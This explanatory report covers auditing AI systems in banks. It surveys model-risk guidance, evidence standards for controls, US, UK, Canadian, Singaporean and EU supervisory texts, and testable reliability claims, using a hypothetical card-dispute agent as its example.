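# Auditing AI systems in companies: measurable controls, incident response and model-risk management

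## What is model risk, and what counts as evidence that it is under control?

Auditing an AI system means checking whether it does what the company running it claims, using records and tests that people who did not build it can inspect. These people may be the company's internal auditors, the accounting firm that examines its controls or, for a bank, the government supervisors who can restrict its business. The builders' confidence in the system is of little use to them. Banks have the longest experience with this problem because they have used mathematical models for decades to help decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold. Their approach, called model-risk management, consists of the inventory, validation, monitoring and governance by which a firm limits the harm its models can do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes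 banking's version as the most mature and adds that nothing in the discipline is intrinsically financial.

### Models and model risk

Supervisors have traditionally defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or mathematical theory to turn data into a numerical estimate. The standard example is a credit score, which a formula calculates from income, debts and payment history to represent the chance of default. Some inputs may be judgements, such as a loan officer's rating of a business plan, as long as the output is a number.

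Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. A model can be wrong because of bad data, a mistaken theory or a coding error. Wrong use is easier to overlook. For example, a formula that predicts default well among salaried workers carries high model risk once a bank applies it to the self-employed, even though the formula is unchanged. The same risk can arise without anyone deciding to use the formula differently, if the bank's customers change. Because every model simplifies, a bank cannot eliminate model risk, but it can identify, estimate and limit it.

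Model-risk management in its present form dates from April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. An OCC bulletin of 2000 had concentrated on validation. The 2011 guidance also covered how banks build, use and govern models, and it made the board responsible for the whole process. Banks were to keep a firm-wide inventory listing each model's purpose, restrictions and validation dates, and to write documentation that someone unfamiliar with a model could follow. The same principles applied to models bought from vendors. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has since replaced SR 11-7 and does not cover generative AI or agents, but the basic concepts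 come from the 2011 text.

### Validation and effective challenge

Validation is a critical check, by people able to object, of whether a model is fit for its use. It traditionally has three parts.

A review of conceptual soundness covers how the developers built the model. The validator reads their documentation, checks that the data are representative of the bank's own customers, compares the method with alternatives, and changes the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. A model is unstable if its score changes sharply when an applicant's income rises by a dollar, even if the model is accurate on average.

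Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the validator takes forecasts for a period that the developers did not use to build the model and counts how often actual outcomes fell outside the forecast range. The Federal Reserve and OCC regard testing on data that the developers set aside as part of development, not a substitute for back-testing. Their example is value-at-risk, a forecast of the loss that a trading desk should exceed only rarely. Something is wrong with the model if losses exceed the forecast often, and something may be wrong if the number of days when they do is about right but those days all fall in the same fortnight.

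Ongoing monitoring covers the model's life after launch. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate, that nobody can alter the code without approval and a log entry, and that the outputs stay reasonably close to those of a comparison model. They also study overrides, when employees set aside the model's answer. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

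A bank could do all of this and learn nothing if the people doing it didn't want to find faults or had no power to get them fixed. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore made "effective challenge" the guiding principle, which they define as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes in the model. It depends on incentives, competence and influence, and Nagaraj and Lee interpret this to mean that challenge has no value if any one of them is missing. A skilled validator whose bonus depends on the launch date doesn't provide effective challenge, and neither does an independent team whose reports nobody has to answer. An outsider can check for influence by asking for past cases in which the bank changed or withdrew a model because validators objected. A bank with no such cases should be able to explain why.

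The agencies regard a model's developer as an important source of information about it, but never as an objective or sufficient one. They are nearly as wary of the model's users. Managers seldom question an error that works in their favour, and they may conclude that a model is sound simply because the results have been good for the bank.

### The three lines of defence

Banks divide these duties among three groups, called lines of defence. *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter of the Basel Committee's guidelines, sets out the current international version of this arrangement. The committee brings together bank supervisors from many countries to agree on common standards. The first line is the business unit that runs the activity. It identifies its own risks, sets up controls and reports whatever risk remains. The second is an independent risk function, which assesses for itself whether those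 controls work and challenges the business where it disagrees. The Basel Committee also expects the risk function to provide evidence of that challenge, so objecting only in conversation is not enough. The third line is independent assurance, usually internal audit, which reviews the other two and reports to the board.

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025), puts model developers in the first line of defense and validators in the second. Internal audit checks whether validations took place on time, whether the model inventory is complete, and whether validators had good grounds for the faults they reported, but it does not repeat the validation.

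The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, holds that risk functions are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge are part of management's decisions. Internal audit is more independent because it answers to the board and stays out of those decisions. An outsider can reasonably give a validator's report more weight than a developer's, but both come from inside management.

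### Policies, controls and evaluations

When an auditor asks for a policy, a control or an evaluation, companies often provide one of the other two. A policy states what people or systems must do. A control prevents, detects or corrects a failure and leaves evidence that it operated. An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's behaviour on a set of cases, with a rule for scoring them. The IIA defines a control more loosely, as any action that manages risk, but an auditor can do little with a measure that leaves no evidence. If a company has only a policy on its chatbot and good test results, nothing yet stops the chatbot from doing harm. The test results become part of a control once the company refuses to launch any version that fails and records each refusal.

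Dual approval of payments, which predates AI, illustrates the difference between a policy, a control and an evaluation. The policy might be that no large payment leaves the bank with only one person's approval. The control is the payment software, which holds each large payment until a second employee releases it from a separate login. The closest equivalent to an evaluation would be to add deliberately incorrect payments to the queue and count how many the second employee stops.

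Auditors assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of such a control. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, distinguishes the two in *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect the errors in question when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. For dual approval, the auditor would check whether one person can hold both logins, whether a clerk can split a payment to stay under the threshold, and whether the second employee sees the customer's original instruction or only what the first employee typed. Operating effectiveness is whether the control worked as designed in practice. To test this, the auditor samples the year's payments and examines who approved each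 one, when, and what they checked.

Two errors at Citigroup illustrate the gap. In April 2024, its staff credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error before a third caught it 90 minutes after posting, according to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the second employee was assigned to check the transaction and that the third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that other controls would have stopped it from leaving. In August 2020, no control stopped Citibank from wiring $894 million to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank had meant to send an interest payment but sent the entire outstanding principal, after three people had reviewed and approved the transfer, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022). An appeals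 court sided with the bank two years later.

An auditor who only counted approvals would have passed the Revlon transfer, because three people had approved it. But the approvals didn't show how carefully any of them had looked at the payment. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) had warned that proof of a sign-off is, by itself, little or no evidence that a review was effective.

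Dual approval may still be effective, since the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. Lake reports that Citigroup internally counted 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, but this tally is not enough to judge the control because it leaves out the wrong payments that checkers stopped. That judgment would require knowing how many wrong payments reached a checker and what share of them got through.

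### What an auditor accepts

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. The weakest is inquiry, such as asking the payments team whether two people approve every large transfer, and it is not enough on its own to conclude that a control works. Observation, in which the auditor watches the team approve transfers, is better, though people tend to be careful when they are being watched. Inspection of documents comes next, and the strongest is re-performance, in which the auditor takes the same payment file, carries out the second check independently and compares the results. Testing over a longer period provides more evidence, and a riskier control requires more evidence. It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working.

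PCAOB staff stress that an auditor may not conclude that a control is effective merely because no errors have turned up; the auditor has to test the control itself. A year without a wrong payment might mean that the second approvers are vigilant, but it might equally mean that the employees whose work they check made no mistakes, so the approvers had nothing to catch.

These rules concern financial reporting, but the accounting profession has begun to apply the same approach to AI. COSO, the committee behind a widely used internal control framework, published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), which pairs minimum expectations for controls with metrics for collecting audit evidence.

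By this standard, much of what companies offer in support of their AI systems is subjective confidence: a developer's impression that the system is reliable, a demonstration that went well, or a manager's signature on a launch form. The auditor obtains the developer's impression through inquiry. A demonstration is observation of a few cases that the presenter chose. The signature has the same weakness as the approvals on the Revlon transfer. Any of these people may be right, and a developer who has spent a year with a system often knows more about its faults than any test would show. But an impression doesn't include a list of the cases tried or a rule for what would have counted as failure, so nobody else can repeat the check. If two developers have opposite impressions, the auditor has no procedure for deciding between them.

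### From a credit score to an agent

A credit-scoring formula suits this scheme well. It takes the same fields for every applicant, and the same inputs always give the same score, so an auditor can recompute any past decision. The borrower later repays or defaults, and the bank can compare its forecast with what happened. One department owns the formula, and it changes only when that department changes it. The fit is close but not perfect, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

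Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to settle card disputes, in which a customer objects to a charge and asks for the money back. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the transaction, and either pays a refund or refuses one. It settles 10,000 disputes a month and may refund up to $200 without approval. A serious error is a refund or refusal that breaks the bank's rules, and the bank's tolerance, the highest rate of serious errors it will accept, is 0.5%. Later uses of this example keep the same figures.

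In this example, the card department is the first line of defence, the model-risk team the second, and internal audit the third. The bank's refund rules are a policy. A block in the payment system on unapproved refunds above $200 is a control, and a set of old disputes with agreed answers could serve as an evaluation. The block limits the cost of any single wrong refund, but it doesn't prevent smaller wrong refunds or wrongful refusals.

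The first difficulty is that both inputs and outputs vary. Customers write whatever they like, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that free-form text lets both the instructions and the quality of the results vary widely within a single task. Generative models, which produce text or other content, also usually generate their output with some randomness, so the same complaint may not get the same answer twice. This weakens the auditor's best tool, re-performance, which means repeating a process to check its result. If an auditor reruns a dispute and the agent refuses a refund that it paid in March, the rerun alone does not show which decision was wrong, or whether the bank's record of March is accurate.

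Outcomes are also harder to observe. A lender can check a credit model's predictions against later defaults, but no comparable event shows whether the agent handled a refund correctly. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may give up, and a wrong refund looks the same in the ledger as a right one. Someone therefore has to read the file and judge the decision, and that reviewer can also be wrong.

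Companies also have less control over changes to generative models. Many of these models come from vendors who, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues note, disclose little about how they built them. Because the models can do many things, people are also more likely to use them in ways that nobody approved. Where a vendor hosts the model, the card department may own the dispute process without controlling every change to the system that runs it.

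Finally, unlike a scoring formula, an agent acts. A credit score has no effect until a person or a rule acts on it, whereas the dispute agent pays the refund itself. Nagaraj and Lee describe an agent as a model in a loop with tools, which observes, plans and takes many steps with limited or delayed human review. What it can do depends on its instructions, tools and permissions as much as on its language model. Validators therefore have to examine the whole deployment, since the same model with a $20,000 limit would pose a different risk.

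## What do bank supervisors now ask of generative AI and agents?

In 2026, US federal supervisors rewrote their model-risk guidance for the first time in fifteen years, but excluded generative AI and agents. Seven months later, the OCC gave its bank examiners a separate framework for those systems, but told banks that the framework creates no expectations for them. British, Canadian and Singaporean supervisors have drafted texts broad enough to include generative AI, though not all of these were in force by late 2026. The European Union regulates some uses of AI by statute. A bank that ran the dispute agent in several countries would face different questions about it in each.

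### The American guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises many banks, jointly issued the new text on 17 April 2026. It is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. It replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on model risk management and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

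The Federal Reserve's new text largely keeps the 2011 definition of a model but adds that the method must be "complex". The agencies now exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total. They also exclude rule-based software that always gives the same result for the same input and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, such as a program that rejects every applicant under 18. A credit score estimated from repayment data is still a model.

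The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also define model risk more narrowly than in 2011, as the potential for adverse financial consequences rather than adverse consequences in general. This matters for any system that makes decisions about customers. If a bank wrongly refuses an $80 refund, the customer bears the loss and the bank is $80 better off, at least at first.

How much attention a model deserves depends on its materiality, the agencies' term for the combination of exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose (what the bank uses it for). A bank may simply list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. The dispute agent can pay out at most $2 million a month without approval (10,000 disputes at $200 each), which in money alone would be a small item at a large bank.

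The agencies kept the principle of effective challenge, but they now hold that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the validators' place in the organisation. Judging rigour requires an auditor to read the validators' work, not just check reporting lines on an organisation chart. The agencies also accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if it considers safeguards such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

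The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking.

For any bank, failure to comply with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, and the Federal Reserve cites its version in a footnote to that sentence. Under the same footnote, supervisors can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

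Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning credit score. For anything it does not cover, the agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. The bank with the dispute agent therefore still has to govern it, but the guidance contains no standard for judging whether the bank has done so well.

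The guidance can also cover only part of a deployment. Suppose the dispute agent consults a conventional fraud score before deciding whether to pay. The score counts as a model under the guidance, so the bank would validate it, but the agent is excluded. A validator who followed the guidance exactly would therefore not check the agent's decision, where serious errors occur.

The OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model-risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites the public to submit evidence, and agencies often issue one before writing new guidance. By early December 2026 there was no clear sign that this one had appeared.

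### Questions in examinations

Bank examiners began asking about AI without waiting for guidance. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, citing three unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had started to raise the subject in routine examinations. Examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked how banks oversee vendors and their subcontractors, protect client data, provide for human oversight and plan for failures. Some questions were about "kill switches", controls that stop a system immediately. One source said that AI now comes up in every examination.

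These accounts show what examiners ask, but not what follows from a poor answer. If a bank merely tells an examiner that it has a kill switch, that is a reply to an inquiry, the kind of evidence the PCAOB ranks lowest. A record of a drill in which staff switched off the dispute agent, showing how long it took and how many refunds still went out, would be much stronger evidence.

State regulators went further in September 2026, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their national association, published a playbook for examining AI. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), it contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it covers generative AI. In mid-November, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination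 Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that states were making AI part of routine supervision of banks and nonbank financial companies, and telling firms how they expected them to document their use of AI.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, as Pape notes, but the OCC supervises the four largest, which are national banks. Most US banks also have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the playbook reaches many institutions to which the federal guidance would seldom apply even if it included generative AI.

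### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order of that autumn, the agency uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. AI researchers usually use the term for a machine that surpasses all human ability. The agency's "SI agents" are ordinary AI agents.

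The OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, because its April bulletin already covers other AI. The framework groups sixteen components, such as testing and privacy, into six pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The table lists the components, slightly shortened, and gives each pillar an invented question that an examiner might ask about the dispute agent.

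| Pillar | Components | Possible question about the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it settle disputes for business customers, or only for consumers? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | How many wrong decisions could it make before anyone noticed? |
| Control | Human review, model-risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops it from paying a refund of $201? |
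| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human review, performance monitoring, reporting | Which executive answers for it, and who sees its error rate? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Who settles 10,000 disputes a month if the bank switches it off? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and challenge | What evidence shows that the $200 block worked all year? |

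In the framework, the OCC suggests sorting systems into risk tiers by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Under the April guidance, that agent would probably not count as a model, because it is rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it.

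The dispute agent would rank differently under the two texts. It would rank low on a test of financial exposure because its monthly payouts are small. It would rank higher on a test of how much the bank has delegated, because it makes the whole decision and nobody reviews a refund of up to $200 before it is paid. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also lists reversibility, the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the system's permissions among the factors. The bank can reverse a wrongful refusal, for instance, if it learns of the error.

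Several components address difficulties that agents pose and credit scores do not. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model-risk work to how fast a system changes, how random it is and how much it relies on models that vendors continuously update. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. For instance, an agent could refuse every dispute with one airline for a day and still keep its monthly error rate within the 0.5% tolerance. Resilience planning may also cover outside agents that use the bank's channels, such as an AI assistant that files disputes for a customer.

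Nearly all of these items use the word "may". According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess their own AI or how they manage its risks. Banks do not have to treat AI as a separate risk category or set a separate risk appetite for it. Examiners are to adjust their work to the importance of each AI use and to the bank's size and complexity.

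Banks will probably still read the framework closely because it lists what examiners may ask. Morrison Foerster recommends it to clients as insight into what examiners consider. The model-risk principles that the agencies did not apply to generative AI in April reappear in November as suggestions. A bank that tests its agent, keeps an inventory and assigns an accountable executive will have answers ready. An examiner cannot cite the framework against a bank that has done none of this, and must instead find a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

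### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the European Union

Supervisory texts in other jurisdictions differ from those in the United States, and from one another, in whom they cover, how binding they are and when they take effect.

| Text | Force | Applies from | Is generative AI inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Guidance; non-compliance alone brings no criticism | 17 April 2026 | No, and neither are agents |
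| US: OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Aid to examiners; no expectations for banks | 4 November 2026 | Yes, it is the main subject |
| US states: examination playbook | Aid to state examiners | September 2026 | Yes |
| UK: SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for banks with approval to use internal capital models | 17 May 2024 | Not by name, but the definition is wide enough |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Supervisory guideline for federally regulated financial institutions | 1 May 2027 | AI is named, with no exception for generative models |
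| Singapore: guidelines on AI risk | Proposed in November 2025 as supervisory guidelines for all financial institutions | Twelve months after the final version, as proposed | Yes, with agents |
| EU: AI Act, credit scoring of individuals | Statute, with fines | 2 August 2026 as enacted; the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest | Yes, if a bank uses it for this purpose |

The British text, SS1/23, comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It is structured like SR 11-7, but its definition of a model allows qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so a decision to refuse a refund, with a written explanation, can count as a model's output. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying their model controls to rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, whereas the American agencies now leave these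 methods out. SS1/23 states expectations and is not itself law, but a named senior manager must take responsibility for the bank's model-risk framework. It applies only to banks with approval to calculate capital from their own models.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025 and gave institutions until May 2027 to prepare. The 2017 version applied to deposit-takers, and the new one adds insurers. OSFI defines a model by how it processes input data to generate results, which do not have to be numbers, and names AI and machine-learning methods among the techniques. OSFI enforces its guidelines through supervision rather than the courts, as the PRA does with its statement.

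The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has drafted separate guidelines for AI that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. MAS asks institutions to keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use on impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance means how far the institution depends on the system with little human involvement, and is close to what the OCC calls transfer of agency. Consultation closed on 31 January 2026. Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS considers how well an institution observes its guidelines when assessing that institution's risk.

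The EU's AI Act is a statute that regulates uses of AI across the whole economy. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except systems used to detect financial fraud. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document it, test its accuracy and design it for human oversight. The bank that uses it must monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act also requires logging. Fines for breaking these obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

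As enacted, the Act applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A bank should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date.

The dispute agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category, since deciding on a refund does not involve evaluating anyone's creditworthiness. If the bank later let the agent raise or lower customers' credit limits after reviewing their finances, the agent would probably become high-risk, even if the underlying language model had not changed. In Britain the agent would most likely count as a model even while it handled only disputes, provided the bank was large enough to have its own approved capital models.

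### The American dispute over the exclusion

The first argument for leaving generative AI out is the amount of work that including it would create. Under SR 11-7, a bank was generally supposed to document and validate a model before using it, and to revisit the validation after a material change. That is manageable for a credit score that the bank re-estimates every two years. But a vendor may replace a language model several times a year, and a bank may use the same model for dozens of tasks. If validation takes four months and a new version arrives every three, each version is replaced before the bank finishes validating it.

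Delay also has drawbacks for customers. The OCC lists faster and more consistent service, better fraud detection and wider access to financial services among the possible benefits of AI, but gives no measurements. The agency had already accepted part of the complaint about burden in a 2025 bulletin, which told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

Regulators have also signalled that the technology is progressing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical (Stanley, 2026, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*). The OCC calls its November framework a living document and expects to revise it regularly. A rule that fixed, say, the number of test conversations for a chatbot could be out of date before banks had finished complying with it.

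This is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to exclude generative AI from general principles. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years because its main principles, such as an inventory and challenge by people able to object, did not depend on a particular technology. The agencies could have applied the same principles to agents and left the methods open, as OSFI has done for AI in general. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that examiners tend to turn principles into checklists, so even loose wording would have slowed banks down. The Canadian guideline will provide some evidence on this, but not before 2027.

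Critics object first to the lack of a standard. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that puts the growth in US lawsuits related to generative AI at 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is less informative than it looks, because few people used generative AI in 2021 and the starting number must have been small. The article also says that standard insurance policies leave large gaps in coverage, which matters more than the lawsuit figure to a bank that has to set its own standard and bear the loss if it chooses badly.

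Some of the critics want legislation. In September 2026, a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had been excluding agentic AI from their guidance that year.

Others think examiners can already do much with their existing powers. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts that the federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI, but argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Stanley likewise holds that banks must deal with the risks even without guidance. Existing law partly supports both views. Federal rules on billing errors bind a bank whether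 a clerk or an AI agent decides the dispute, and a wrongful refusal can violate them.

The harder objection is that examiners may be unable to make a bank fix a problem before it causes serious harm. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. She warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of risks that AI makes possible, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her immediate concern is cyberattacks, but the same limits would apply to an examiner who found fault with a bank's own AI agent.

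One such policy affects the footnote that preserves action against unsafe or unsound practices. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define such a practice mainly by whether it has materially harmed a bank's financial condition, or is likely to. The dispute agent's errors could almost never meet that test. At the tolerance of 0.5% it makes 50 serious errors a month, and if all of them were wrong refunds of $200, the bank would lose $10,000 a month. At ten times the tolerance it would lose $100,000 a month, which is trivial for a bank with $30 billion in assets. An examiner who wanted the agent fixed would have to rely on consumer-protection law, but Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau most of the power to enforce that law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

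## How can "we trust this system" be rewritten as a claim that can fail?

US bank supervisors have set no standard for generative AI or agents, so a bank that uses either has to write its own. MLCommons (2025), a non-profit consortium that builds shared tests for AI, asked its community which evaluations they would need before deciding whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. The answer "we trust this system" is useless to an auditor because no test result or later event would contradict it. To be checkable, an answer must specify in advance what would count as failure.

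### The parts of a behavioural control

A behavioural control limits how often an AI system may do something wrong. It needs eight parts, which the table shows for the dispute agent.

| Part | What the bank must state | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Which system the claim covers | The current model version, instructions and tools, with the $200 limit |
| Population | Which cases the claim covers | All card disputes the agent settles in a calendar month, about 10,000 |
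| Measure | What the bank counts | Serious errors as a share of those disputes |
| Threshold | The worst acceptable result | 0.5% |
| Confidence | How sure the bank must be | 95% |
| Owner | Who answers for the result | The head of card disputes |
| Action on breach | What the owner must do if the claim fails | Take the agent out of service the same day and give its work to clerks |
| Evidence | What an outsider can inspect | The reviewed files, the reviewers' verdicts, the calculation and a record of any shutdown |

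"The dispute agent is reliable" can be rewritten as "In each calendar month, this version of the agent makes serious errors in no more than 0.5% of the disputes it settles, and the bank shows this with 95% confidence by reviewing randomly chosen files." If the bank cannot show this, the head of card disputes takes the agent out of service that day.

The choice of population matters because an average can hide a group of customers whom the agent treats badly. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 disputes concern subscriptions, and the agent makes serious errors in 5% of those and none of the others. It makes 50 serious errors, or 0.5% of the total, and passes. A bank that wants to protect subscription customers needs a separate threshold for their disputes.

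The bank also has to choose its error measure before it sees the results, because the same errors can produce more than one correct rate. If the agent refuses 2,000 disputes a month and all 50 errors are wrongful refusals, the error rate is 0.5% of all disputes but 2.5% of refusals.

The confidence requirement determines who bears the burden of proof. A reviewer who reads ten files and finds no errors can truthfully report no evidence that the error rate exceeds 0.5%, but showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes far more files. The control should require the bank to show that the rate is below 0.5%, because otherwise the bank could pass by reviewing very few files.

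The owner needs the authority to stop the agent, or a breach will be reported but the agent will keep running. It also helps to decide the response beforehand, since a manager with a backlog of disputes will be tempted to give the agent another month. An auditor can then find that the control did not operate as designed, even in a year when the agent made few errors. This would be the finding if the bank skipped its June review, or measured 0.9% in July and was still running the agent in August.

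### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks make such claims in a standard document, the Profile, which a bank would issue for each agent it runs. Michael Hsu formerly led the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency and co-chairs an MLCommons working group that includes several banks. The paper is a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026. Its examples are illustrative, and by early December no bank had publicly reported using a Profile.

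The working group had already made the basic argument in July to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) says that assurance has to cover a defined context, a defined set of actions and the institution's own controls, and that a single claim that a system is "safe" is too broad to test.

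A Profile therefore makes what Hsu and colleagues call a bounded claim: the agent functions reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. In their notation, the scope of a deployment D is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the operating domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the control envelope. The Profile adds four items to this scope:

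P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, F is the minimum conditions or "floors", V is the conditions under which the claim remains valid, and I is the identity of the issuer, the deployment and the method. These symbols are a checklist and aren't used to calculate a score. A reader can use them to see at once if a bank has left something out, such as the prohibited actions.

The autonomy tier depends on what the agent does alone and on who takes over when it cannot continue. Hsu and colleagues adapted the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The last column below applies it to disputes.

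| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | A dispute agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests only | Not applicable, since a person does the task | Summarises a complaint for a clerk |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person requests | The person | Drafts one refusal letter when a clerk asks |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving each material action | The person, at any point | Prepares a refund that a clerk approves |
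| T3 | Handles the whole task within limits and requests help when uncertain or at set triggers | A person, after a handoff | Pays refunds up to $200 and passes unclear disputes to a clerk |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Pays refunds up to $200 and, after a fault, freezes the dispute and pays nothing |

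If nobody has specified an agent's limits or fallback, it gets status U (unprofiled), which Hsu and colleagues treat as a finding that the bank must fix or formally accept. The tier also depends on what people do in practice. If clerks approve a T2 agent's proposals without checking them, the agent is really at T3. A higher tier isn't always riskier, because a T4 agent that stops safely may do less harm than a T3 agent whose human backup isn't paying attention.

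The operating domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases in finance, including dispute resolution. An agent should recognise requests outside its domain and stop, refuse or pass them on. If a customer asks the dispute agent to restructure a mortgage and it tries, it fails on this axis even if its advice is good.

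Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes of action, which run from reading data to creating further agents and depend mainly on how hard an action is to undo. Drafting an email for a person is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse and moving funds is irreversible. A card refund is hard to classify because it moves money that the bank can sometimes recover by debiting the account again. However refunds are classified, the dispute agent's Profile would permit them up to $200 and might prohibit the agent from changing a credit limit or altering its own permissions.

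The control envelope is the set of restrictions around the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps, logs and a kill switch. The draft lists 55 controls in six layers. A Profile records which ones the bank has chosen and tests whether they exist in the running system, but it leaves the choice to the bank and its regulators. A bank could therefore issue an accurate Profile for an agent with weak controls, and a reader would still have to judge whether those controls were enough.

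Each axis suggests a way to prove the claim wrong. An assessor can look for approvals that nobody read, send the agent a request outside its domain, check whether its login permits a prohibited action, or look for a documented control that is missing from the live configuration.

### Floors, expiry and levels of evidence

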